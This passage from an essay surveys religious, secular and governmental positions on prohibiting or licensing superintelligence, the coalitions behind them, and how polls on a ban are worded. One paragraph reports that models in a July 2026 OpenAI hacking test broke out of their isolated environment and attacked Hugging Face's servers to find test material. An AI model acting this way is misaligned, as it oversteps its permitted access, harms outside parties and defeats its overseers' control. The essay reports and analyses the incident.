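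Leo XIV concludes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He probably means that nobody should treat humanity as a stage to get past, since the sentence follows a long discussion of people who want to leave the human condition behind. If he meant that nothing should outperform humans, he would be ruling out superintelligence for good. That reading is less likely, because he grants elsewhere that AI already surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity, and he calls the benefits tangible. On the more likely reading, he could accept a superintelligence only if people directed it, because he wants human intelligence, with its conscience and freedom, always to guide technical innovation.

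Pope Leo asks governments for robust laws, independent oversight and, at times, "a slower pace in adopting AI", which is well short of a ban. He also wants to "disarm" AI, by which he means ending the race for ever more powerful algorithms and freeing the technology from monopolies. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes him for never discussing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what humans can) or the catastrophes that leading scientists fear from it. It points out that an earlier Vatican document, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), discussed both. Leo may have left them out deliberately, because he warns that any statement about AI soon goes out of date, and encyclicals are meant to last.

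Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan and professor of moral philosophy who advises the Vatican on AI, is much more direct. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, he supports the conditional prohibition, which would not permit superintelligence to be developed without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. Despite its title, the essay is an opinion piece and lacks the authority of Leo's letter. Some of his reasons would still apply if both conditions were met. He thinks AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and he finds it morally unacceptable for people to hand over too many critical decisions, which they could do even with a perfectly safe system.

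Benanti also attributes human intelligence to the soul, a "divine spark" that computation cannot produce. One reader replied that even if humans have souls and machines don't, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so lacking one puts no limit on what a machine can accomplish. This reply seems right, and it matters for policy. A machine without wisdom could still design a weapon, but a believer who is sure that machines never truly think might conclude that superintelligence is impossible and needs no rules. Benanti does not draw this conclusion.

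Pope Leo has spoken about AI several times since May. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, noted that he had been talking about a pause long before several AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September. Later that month, he told reporters on a flight from France that he was "not in panic mode" about a catastrophe, but "we can't just sit back" (Dulle, 2026, *Pope Leo is not 'in panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*). On 30 October he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the future of AI is not fixed, and that people have a responsibility to guide its applications and "when necessary, reject" them (Marcus, 2026, *Report from the Vatican*). He said the most urgent task is to identify international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, 2026, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional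 ethical framework*). Such an institution could support licensing or a prohibition, and he has not said which he prefers.

Other Catholics have gone further. For *Experts*, Christian (2026) interviewed Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on Church teaching, and Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist in a Vatican working group on AI. Sanders called the warnings from AI leaders reasonable and overdue. Green thought people should respect the judgement of those closest to the technology. An atheist could share Green's reason for deferring to experts, and it would equally support building superintelligence if the same experts one day declared it safe.

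### Tools, idols and the right to refuse

For most other faiths, the evidence is thinner and often second-hand. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026) summarises ten traditions in a draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, which presents religious views to the governments of large economies. Richardson acknowledges that some have no formal position on AI, so she reports what individual members think. The Future of Life Institute's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* collects guest essays by religious thinkers, most of them from 2024 and 2025.

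Many of these writers agree that AI is acceptable as a tool. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, declared that people make AI and that it must never supplant the image of God, which Christians believe only humans bear. In 2023 Southern Baptists passed a resolution asking for careful regulation. Jasjit Singh, a Sikh scholar, accepts tools that lead people towards good outcomes and social harmony, and Sikh writers want AI to promote *seva*, or selfless service. None of this is a policy on superintelligence, though a machine that nobody can control would be hard to describe as a tool.

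In May 2025 Johnnie Moore, Samuel Rodriguez and other evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about that distinction. Richardson reports that they wanted rapid development of AI tools for practical problems and opposed autonomous, uncontrollable machines. They objected to a lack of control rather than to great ability, so Moore's later moral objection to superintelligence may rest mainly on its danger. But people who sign a joint letter often believe more than it states, so this one doesn't settle why he objects.

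Other evangelicals and conservative Christians worry more about the family. A 2025 statement in the religious magazine *First Things* called for technology that dignifies work and strengthens households. Its supporters could easily oppose even a safe superintelligence, because it would leave parents with no work to teach their children.

Another common worry is idolatry. Elizabeta Kitanovich, an Eastern Orthodox theologian, thinks machines cannot repent or understand anything spiritually, and so cannot bear responsibility for decisions about human lives. In her view, people who give them moral authority are making idols. Gerrit W. Gong, an apostle of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, warns against treating AI as "god-like", and his church's handbook tells members that AI cannot replace divine inspiration. Yaqub Chaudhary, a Muslim scholar at Cambridge, fears that people could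 come to treat AI with something close to worship.

This objection would probably get stronger as AI became safer, because a superintelligence that was always right and kind might tempt nearly everyone to worship it, while few people would be tempted to worship a machine that kept making mistakes. But people can commit idolatry without superintelligence, and no government can stop them by limiting training runs. Gong's own proposal is to make AI "as morally good as we make it powerful", which assumes that development continues.

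In his Future of Life Institute essay on a good future from an Islamic perspective, Chaudhary mainly demands that individuals and whole communities keep the right to refuse AI in their infrastructure, products and institutions. Benanti, a Catholic, likewise wants a fundamental right to live free of AI, so a Muslim and a Catholic have reached the same norm, apparently by different routes. Superintelligence would make this right very hard to exercise, because even a village that refuses smartphones can't refuse the effects of a machine that transforms the world's economy and armies. Anyone who takes the right seriously has a strong reason to forbid superintelligence until people consent, and perhaps afterwards too, because a majority does not consent on behalf of the minority.

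Chaudhary's view is only one among Muslims. Richardson also reports the view of Mayssoun Olabi, a Muslim journalist, who places AI in a long history of technologies that people resisted at first. Olabi thinks the moral question is whether people use AI appropriately, and she warns them not to rely on it for religious rulings because it lacks scholarship and lived context. She could accept licensed building if the licence controlled the uses.

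Jewish tradition has an unusually direct precedent for making artificial beings. In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira finds that the man cannot speak and returns him to dust. The passage does not condemn Rava. In later legends of the golem, an artificial servant made of clay, the maker often has to switch it off in the end. A reader could conclude from these stories that creating such a being is permissible and that the danger is losing control of it, which fits a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban.

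David Zvi Kalman, who studies Jewish thought and technology, expects the most distinctive Jewish contribution to come from communal practice instead of theology. Jewish communities have long decided together which devices to use and when, most obviously on the Sabbath. Like Chaudhary's right to refuse, this practice depends on being able to switch technology off locally. Kalman also points out that the recent use of AI in war shapes how Jewish leaders see AI, so their views may reflect current events as much as scripture.

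One Buddhist contributor to the Future of Life Institute warns against utopian promises of effortless satisfaction and frictionless choice, and recommends that people cultivate freedom of attention. Buddhists traditionally trace suffering to craving, so a superintelligence that immediately satisfied every desire would make suffering worse. Richardson finds that Buddhists with Western influences often emphasise existential risk and fear that AI will amplify greed and ignorance, while some in Asia welcome robot monks and expect people and machines to develop together.

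Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, has drawn on Shinto to propose AI systems modelled on *kami*, the spirits that guard a particular river, forest or village. Each system would belong to a community and answer to it. This is an alternative to a single central superintelligence, which would not be local even if it were proven safe. Many small systems could still be very powerful together, so Tang's model does not set a limit that regulators could apply to each system's capabilities.

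The Hindu evidence is the least helpful. The essay for the Future of Life Institute expresses hope that AI will improve welfare, sustainability and "spiritual evolution". Richardson relies mostly on the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit, which covers economic growth, access and trusted AI. She connects it with Hindu ideas of universal happiness, but governments negotiated it, and a secular state could have agreed to nearly all of it. Both texts support building useful AI under rules, but neither gives a distinctively Hindu reason for or against superintelligence.

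Twenty-five bishops and archbishops from across Africa met in Nairobi in July 2025 to consider how a race to artificial general intelligence could affect African culture and society. In November 2024, Christian and Muslim leaders meeting in Abuja agreed that they should help decide Nigeria's direction on AI through education and governance. Participants at the two meetings agreed more on the need to have a say in AI than on any particular rule.

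Richardson asks G20 governments for an international standard with regulatory oversight, protection for children, cheap or free technology for poorer countries and a ban on autonomous weapons. She does not ask for a ban on superintelligence, even a conditional one, although she reports that religious leaders from several faiths had supported a call for one. She was preparing the draft for the American presidency of the G20, which had made AI innovation a priority, so she may have asked only for what she thought the audience would accept.

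### Companies and campaigners consult faith leaders

Religious leaders form these views in contact with companies and campaigners, who now consult them. IBM and Microsoft signed the Vatican's Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the launch of Leo's encyclical. The critic in Transformer found it worrying that Olah was clearer than the pope about the need to redistribute the wealth from AI. A reader commented below the article that the head of an AI company would rather be lectured on data and water use than face a demand for independent testing before any release.

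Leo XIV argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. A company that consults a rabbi or a bishop still decides whom to invite and which advice to take. These conversations also tend to be about how a system should behave rather than whether to build it. A faith leader who helps improve a chatbot's answers about grief has not agreed that anyone should build superintelligence, but the company may find it easier to say that it has listened to religion.

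The campaign against superintelligence has been at least as active. The Future of Life Institute argues that about 84% of people belong to a traditional religion, while a small, unrepresentative group makes the decisions about AI. It gives grants, hosts the guest essays and helps organise meetings. At the Vatican in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, urged the Church to draw a line between helpful tools and a "digital god". William Jones, who runs the programme, led sessions for the African bishops and welcomed Latter-day Saints to a conference in Salt Lake City. He was also one of three lead writers of Richardson's draft.

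This weakens the evidence, though there is nothing improper in it. When a Baptist, a Hindu and an African bishop all distinguish tools from superintelligence, they may have found the distinction in their own traditions or heard it from the same person. It is also more telling that the G20 draft did not recommend a prohibition, because one of its lead writers worked for an organisation that wanted one.

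### Secular objections

A secular humanist can object to superintelligence on the grounds that it could make people unfree. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave is therefore unfree even if the master is kind. People living under a benevolent superintelligence that they could not correct would be in the same position. Pettit was writing about human masters, but his argument depends on the power being uncontrolled, not on who holds it.

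The same concern for self-government applies to the companies that build AI. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticises technology "prophets" who present a godlike superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. If the public believes this, it will see no decision to make. Someone with this objection would probably support a conditional prohibition, because she would want proof that people could correct the system and a real choice about whether to build it. She might change her mind if people could reliably overrule the system and switch it off.

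Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, usually begin with the risk of extinction. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and believes it is trying its best, agreed about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence.

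How much such a risk matters depends on whose lives count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of that time. Anyone who gives equal weight to all the people who might ever live should therefore accept such a delay to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On this view, a prohibition sacrifices little as long as it works and eventually ends. A permanent ban would sacrifice a lot if superintelligence could make the future much better, and a prohibition that only careful developers obeyed could increase the danger.

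Some people share the consequentialist's values but not the fear. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. He has argued for years that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals and does not imply a desire for power. People who accept this have little reason to support a prohibition, though they may still want ordinary safety engineering. They would have to reconsider if AI systems often sought power or escaped their limits while pursuing harmless goals.

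In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model without giving them direct access to the internet. The models broke out of their isolated environment, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and attacked its servers. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) compares the models to a student who leaves the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong accepts that they had no malice and thinks this is the worrying part, because a capable system with a narrow goal can combine hundreds of harmless steps into something its designers never imagined.

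Even so, Zhong insists that people must never refuse to develop and use AI, and should speed up its governance instead. Zhong thinks that Europe's strict rules discourage innovation and that America neglects safety by relying on the market.

In November *Qiushi* itself published a stronger warning. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warns that AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival during an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly becomes more capable. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, notes that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. He also reports that Matt Sheehan, an American expert on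 Chinese AI policy, calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, though it may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing Yuan wants red lines that nobody may cross and AI that always stays under human control, but also reasonable room for industry to experiment and respect for each state's right to choose its own form of regulation. Of the four policies, licensed building comes closest to this position. Qing also emphasizes development in the essay, citing the World Bank and writing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of venture capital in the industry, while most developing countries are left out. A worldwide freeze would preserve this gap, so poorer countries might reasonably ask for something in return for agreeing to one.

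Qing is also sceptical about agreement on values. Most governments already endorse human-centred AI that does good, but they disagree about how to rank fairness, safety and development, and their talks go on for years without a decision. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive projects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and building trust from there. Rawls similarly described how trust grows through cooperation. Both approaches have the same drawback here, which is that superintelligence may arrive before that trust develops.

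### The case for building

People who favour building superintelligence also have moral and sometimes religious reasons. *Building God, Fearing Doom* (Woodward, 2026) introduces a podcast about the belief systems of Silicon Valley, where some people expect AI to cure disease, extend life and even overcome death. If death is the greatest evil, humanity has a very strong reason to work on a technology that could end it, and to do so quickly, because people who might have been saved die during each year of delay.

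A rough calculation shows how strong this reason can be. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths but has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Building it now would kill 800 million people on average. If we wait, 60 million people die each year, so after about 13 years the delay has led to more deaths among existing people than it could prevent, even if it removes the risk completely. Hubinger's estimate looks like a decisive reason to stop for someone who counts future generations, but it can support going ahead after a fairly short pause for someone who counts only people alive today. The calculation assumes that superintelligence would conquer death, and nobody knows whether it would.

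Transhumanists are more cautious than their critics sometimes suggest. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom wants people to have the chance to explore ways of living that human biology now rules out, such as living much longer or being more intelligent. He names global security, technological progress and wide access as basic conditions for this, and gives priority to avoiding disasters that would permanently end the project. A transhumanist like him could support licensed building or a conditional prohibition, but not a permanent ban. If narrower tools could provide the same benefits, his reason for wanting superintelligence would be much weaker.

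Some transhumanists are religious. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, which is independent of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, starts from the Latter-day Saint belief that human beings can become like God. Its members affirm that science and technology are among the means God has ordained to bring this about, including immortality and resurrection. The Christian Transhumanist Association holds that Christ calls people to help renew creation, which includes working against illness and death.

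These believers agree with Leo XIV that human beings should become more than they are. But Leo thinks only God's grace can achieve this, while they think God may work through scientific research. No experiment can show which view is right. Neither association's affirmation includes a policy on superintelligence, though a permanent ban would be hard to reconcile with either. Members who concluded that superintelligence would be cruel, or would serve only its owners, would have a religious reason to wait.

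Accelerationists want technology to advance as fast as possible. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. He believes that markets and technology are good for people, so in principle he should change his mind if AI turned out to kill more people than it saved. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who helped found the "effective accelerationism" movement in 2022, argues from thermodynamics that life spreads because it captures and uses energy well, and that advanced civilisations continue the process. The movement's founding notes express no particular loyalty to biological life, so evidence that humans would lose out might not trouble some people who accept them.

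Both men would prefer no special rule. Christian reports that Trump sounded similar in September 2026, when he told the UN General Assembly that he planned to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". But he was proposing "superintelligence" as a new name for artificial intelligence in general, so he may have been thinking more of chatbots and data centres than of a machine that outperforms everyone.

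A smaller group would welcome machines that replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), regards intelligent machines as humanity's offspring, who will leave their parents behind. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from reward, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will probably succeed humans and that people should prepare for this without fear. He distrusts attempts to control AI centrally and prefers cooperation between different kinds of minds.

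Many people find this view monstrous, but there is a serious moral argument for it. If what matters is intelligence, knowledge or happiness, it seems arbitrary to insist that these exist only in human bodies. Parents hope their children will surpass them, and they do not usually demand permanent control over them. An opponent can answer that dying of old age is very different from being killed by one's children, and that nobody has asked the world's eight billion people whether they want successors.

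Supporters of succession disagree about policy. Sutton's position fits best with having no special rule. Daniel Faggella, a writer on AI, wants a "worthy successor" whose existence would be more valuable than humanity's, but he favours international coordination first because he expects a commercial or military race to produce something worse. Any evidence that the machines would have no experiences should trouble both of them. Bostrom has compared a future full of technical marvels, with nobody there to enjoy them, to a Disneyland without children.

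### What proof of safety would settle

The table lists the policy closest to each view. Few of these people say what would change their minds, so much of the last column is inference.

| View | Ground | Nearest policy | Fact that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV | Technology must serve persons, and only grace makes people more than human | Licensed building, judging by his requests about AI in general | Evidence that oversight cannot keep AI under human direction |
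| Benanti | AI must remain a tool, and people must keep responsibility | Conditional prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety together with public consent |
| Moore and allied evangelicals | Only humans bear God's image, and uncontrollable machines threaten them | Conditional prohibition, or a permanent ban if creation is wrong in itself | Proof of control, unless creation is wrong in itself |
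| Kitanovich and Gong | Machines cannot repent or replace inspiration | Regulation of AI, with no stated policy on superintelligence | Evidence that people could not use it without treating it as an authority |
| Chaudhary | Individuals and communities must be able to refuse AI | None stated, though the ground favours a prohibition until people consent | A practical way for whole communities to opt out |
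| Olabi and Singh | A tool is good if people use it well | Licensed building | Evidence that no licence could prevent serious misuse |
| Kalman | Communities should set their own limits | None stated | A system that communities could switch off locally |
| Buddhist critics of effortless satisfaction | Instant satisfaction feeds craving and weakens attention | None stated | Evidence that superintelligence strengthened people's attention |
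| Defenders of self-government | Nobody should live under power they cannot correct | Conditional prohibition | A system that people could reliably overrule |
| Consequentialists who count future people | Extinction would cost all future lives | Conditional prohibition | Much lower risk, or proof that a prohibition helps reckless builders |
| Qing Yuan | Countries need development, and humans must keep control | Licensed building | Evidence that red lines do not hold |
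| Transhumanists such as Bostrom | People should be able to outgrow biological limits | Licensed building or conditional prohibition | Narrower tools that bring the same benefits |
| Religious transhumanists | God works through technology to renew humanity | None stated, though a permanent ban conflicts with the ground | Evidence that the machines would be cruel or serve only their owners |
| Accelerationists | Progress saves lives, or intelligence should spread | No special rule | For Andreessen, evidence that AI costs more lives than it saves |
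| Supporters of succession | Valuable minds need not be human | No special rule, or coordination first | Evidence that the successors would have no experiences |

Proof that superintelligence would not kill people, and that people could correct it, would answer the consequentialist's main objection and most of the objection from self-government. It would probably also satisfy many evangelicals. It would rule out the danger Qing Yuan fears most, though poorer countries would still want their share of the benefits.

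The same proof would do little to reassure a Buddhist who thinks that easy satisfaction is harmful, or an Orthodox Christian who fears that people will treat the machine as an idol. It would not give Chaudhary's communities a way to refuse. Parents would still have no work to teach their children, and someone who believes that only God may create a mind greater than ours would still object. These people could support a conditional prohibition today, but once scientists were satisfied, only the condition of public consent would keep it in force.

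For some supporters of succession, proof of control would make superintelligence less attractive. Benanti requires a scientific consensus that people can control the machine. Sutton does not want people to control it, and a superintelligence that served humanity forever would not be the successor Moravec hoped for. Benanti and Sutton could agree that a safety test had soundly demonstrated control and still draw opposite conclusions about whether to build the machine.

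## The coalition for a conditional prohibition and how long it could last

People who fear superintelligence for very different reasons have already signed the same texts. Between September 2025 and March 2026, campaigners published three statements that ask for a conditional prohibition in almost identical words. In September 2026 a group of governments published a weaker declaration about keeping AI under human control.

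### Three statements in six months

A roundtable of scientists, technology leaders and scholars of various faiths issued *Fraternity in the age of AI* in Rome on 12 September 2025, addressed to Pope Leo XIV, world leaders and all people of good will. Most of the appeal sets out principles for AI in general, for example that AI must never make life-or-death decisions and that nobody should monopolise its benefits. Another principle is that AI must remain a tool and never become an authority. From this the signatories conclude that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and "clear and broad public consent". They also want a binding treaty and an independent body with the power to enforce it. Benanti makes several of the same demands in his essay, including the right to live free of AI, so the essay and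 the appeal are probably not independent evidence.

The Statement on Superintelligence followed forty days later, on 22 October. O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, reported its release for the Associated Press that day, although the press release on the Future of Life Institute's website now carries a date in March 2026. The thirty-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" a broad scientific consensus on safety and control and "strong public buy-in". A preamble lists the concerns behind it, from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to human extinction. Almost anyone worried about AI could find their own concern on the list.

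The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck also signed. O'Brien describes their presence as an attempt by the institute to appeal to Donald Trump's political movement. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told O'Brien that he had written to the heads of all the major American AI developers but did not expect them to sign. He hoped to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

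*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) is much longer, with 33 principles. One repeats the conditional prohibition almost word for word. Others concern chatbots that form emotional bonds with children, the legal liability of AI companies, and personhood for AI systems, which the declaration rejects. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) describes how a coalition of faith groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations wrote the declaration over several workshops. The coalition ratified it in New Orleans in late January and published it on 4 March.

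Endorsers of the conditional prohibition include the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. Several people whose other views on AI are hard to connect with a policy also endorsed it, including David Zvi Kalman and Audrey Tang. So did Joshua Cohen, the philosopher who wrote about Rawls's doubts that a full overlapping consensus is possible. Marianna Richardson and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association also endorsed it, even though Richardson's draft for the G20 did not ask governments for any prohibition.

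### What governments have signed

On 21 September 2026, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week, Finland and Norway released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By then, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, according to the Finnish president's announcement (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). The number of countries had risen to 26 by 25 September, but did not include the United States or China (Perspektif, *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı*, 2026).

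The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. They do not mention superintelligence or propose any prohibition.

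The signatories include the leaders of Norway, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Their governments have little in common, but they could agree because the text appeals to safety and security, which every government wants, and leaves each free to decide what human control requires. This resembles what Taylor recommended for human rights, except that the leaders agreed on a direction for policy and hardly at all on a norm.

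The next day, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the declaration but asked for more. He wanted every country to license AI companies before they develop a system and again before they release it, hold them liable for harm, and shut out those that do not comply. He also asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly AI that repeatedly improves itself. These demands amount to licensed development with a narrower prohibition added. Aguirre may regard them as a route to the full prohibition, since a developer who could not guarantee control would get no licence. Even so, his institute, which is behind the prohibition campaign, asked governments for something closer to what they already found acceptable than the full prohibition.

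### What the polls measure

Campaigners cite polls as evidence that people already support a prohibition, and public support is also one of the conditions for lifting it.

The Future of Life Institute released a poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), together with the Statement on Superintelligence. The polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then rated possible benefits and risks before giving an overall position.

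The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), reports that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is safe and controllable, or should never be developed. It also reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% into 30% who said "never" and 34% who would allow superhuman AI after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Both groups oppose building it today. But Hardin's press release leaves out the word "never" and gives the whole 64% as the share who want to wait for scientific agreement, although only about half of them chose that answer.

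Tegmark also said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He evidently reached this figure by subtracting the 5% from 100%. The remaining 95% includes 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous, a few who were unsure, and about 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which is more or less what the racing companies are already doing. The poll supports saying that a large majority of Americans, about two-thirds, oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions.

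The institute commissioned another poll on the declaration's principles. *New Poll* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) reports that it surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The full questions are in *AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Respondents rated the conditional prohibition under the heading "Keeping Humans in Charge", with no definition of superintelligence and no argument against the proposal. They had just chosen between several pairs of long statements about human control and fast progress. Agreement was 69%, the lowest figure for any principle in the institute's summary, and nearly a quarter of respondents were not sure.

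The AI Policy Institute, an American group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports how they answered when they had to choose between policies. *2025 Poll Results* (ControlAI, 2025) summarises an earlier British poll, which the campaign group ControlAI commissioned from YouGov in January 2025.

| Poll | What respondents considered | Result |
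|---|---|---|
| Britain, January 2025 (ControlAI) | Prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| US, October 2025 (Bryson Gillette) | Several positions on superhuman AI | 30% never, 34% only once safe, 16% build it, 16% ambiguous |
| US, February 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | The conditional prohibition, with no alternative | 69% agree, 9% disagree |
| US, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it, with no alternative | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
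| US, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| US, June 2026 (AI Policy Institute) | The same ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed, although the ban's wording stayed almost the same. This suggests that many people who agree with a prohibition when a pollster reads it to them would be satisfied with strong regulation. It does not show that most people oppose a prohibition on superintelligence, because the ban in the June survey was far stricter and covered every AI system more powerful than those that existed at the time. The guardrails also included measures to stop AI from evading human control, so voters may have thought that these would prevent the worst outcomes. The British poll is similarly ambiguous, because 71% also supported a licensing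 system and many of the same people must have approved of both.

Campaign groups commissioned all of these polls. But a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned with technological competition, found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The general preference for safety rules over speed therefore does not depend on who paid for the poll, although Gallup did not ask about a prohibition.

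Little of this is evidence about the rest of the world. The Social Europe essay *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* argues that European publics want rules for AI rather than bans. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which draws on surveys from more than thirty countries, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate it. Those surveys are about AI in general, so people there might still reject superintelligence, but we can't infer that from American answers.

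The published results also don't show whether ordinary believers share their leaders' opinions about superintelligence. The October report compares men with women, old with young, and people who know a lot about AI with people who know little, but it does not compare Catholics, Muslims, evangelicals and atheists.

### Consensus, truce or coincidence

In a truce, parties that could harm one another agree not to. The coalition is not a truce, because hardly any of its signatories could build superintelligence. Bannon, Rice and the teachers' union gave up nothing by signing. A truce would need the signatures of the AI companies, the United States and China, none of which have signed.

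The coalition is partly an overlapping consensus. Bengio, Benanti and Moore support the prohibition on moral grounds that are clearly their own, and none of them is likely to drop it because his side has become more powerful. But a list of names is weak evidence that whole doctrines support the prohibition. People who disagreed with the statement did not sign it, and an evangelical's signature shows only that one evangelical found reasons to support it. Endorsements from organisations are stronger evidence, because a union or a church council has to answer to its members. However, anyone can endorse the declaration online, so its list of organisations includes a travel website and a sports photography business. At least fifteen of its individual endorsers work for the Future of Life Institute.

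For other members, "coincidence of demands" seems more accurate. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his signature by complaining about AI that grooms children, fills the internet with slop and sells advertising, which he thinks is what companies really mean by superintelligence. Governments could fix all of these problems while a laboratory elsewhere built a machine that outperforms all humans. They could also prohibit such machines without fixing any of the problems. He and Bengio want the same prohibition but seem to mean different things by superintelligence.

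The declaration's signatories say only that they "agree with the spirit" of its principles. This let a very broad group sign 33 principles, some as specific as criminal penalties for executives. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration while noting that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work. Another signatory could have signed because of the clauses on children and have doubts about the one on superintelligence, and we couldn't tell from the list of signatories.

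Still, the declaration goes deeper than the October statement. Its preamble describes a shared conviction that AI "should serve humanity, not the reverse", which is at least the beginning of the common idea that Rawls thought a consensus needs. But this idea is very loose. Marc Andreessen also believes that AI should serve humanity, and he concludes that people should build it as fast as possible.

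The preamble excludes more people than it needs to. It says that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself" and presents the coalition as rejecting that path. Rawls also leaves some people out, but only those who refuse to offer others fair terms. Someone who wants machines to replace humanity whether or not people agree would be unreasonable in his sense, but a transhumanist who wants to live for three hundred years and would let everyone else choose not to would still be reasonable. The preamble groups the two together, along with the Christian and Mormon transhumanists, who believe that God wants people to change.

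Many Americans share such hopes. In the October poll, 58% thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 53% thought the same about expanding human capabilities and consciousness. David Wood, who chairs London Futurists and wrote a book in favour of abolishing ageing, endorsed the declaration. He presumably read "altering humanity" narrowly or relied on the word "spirit". The thirty-word statement has no such preamble, so people like him can sign it without reservations. That may make it the better candidate for an overlapping consensus, although it says much less.

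### From thirty words to a treaty

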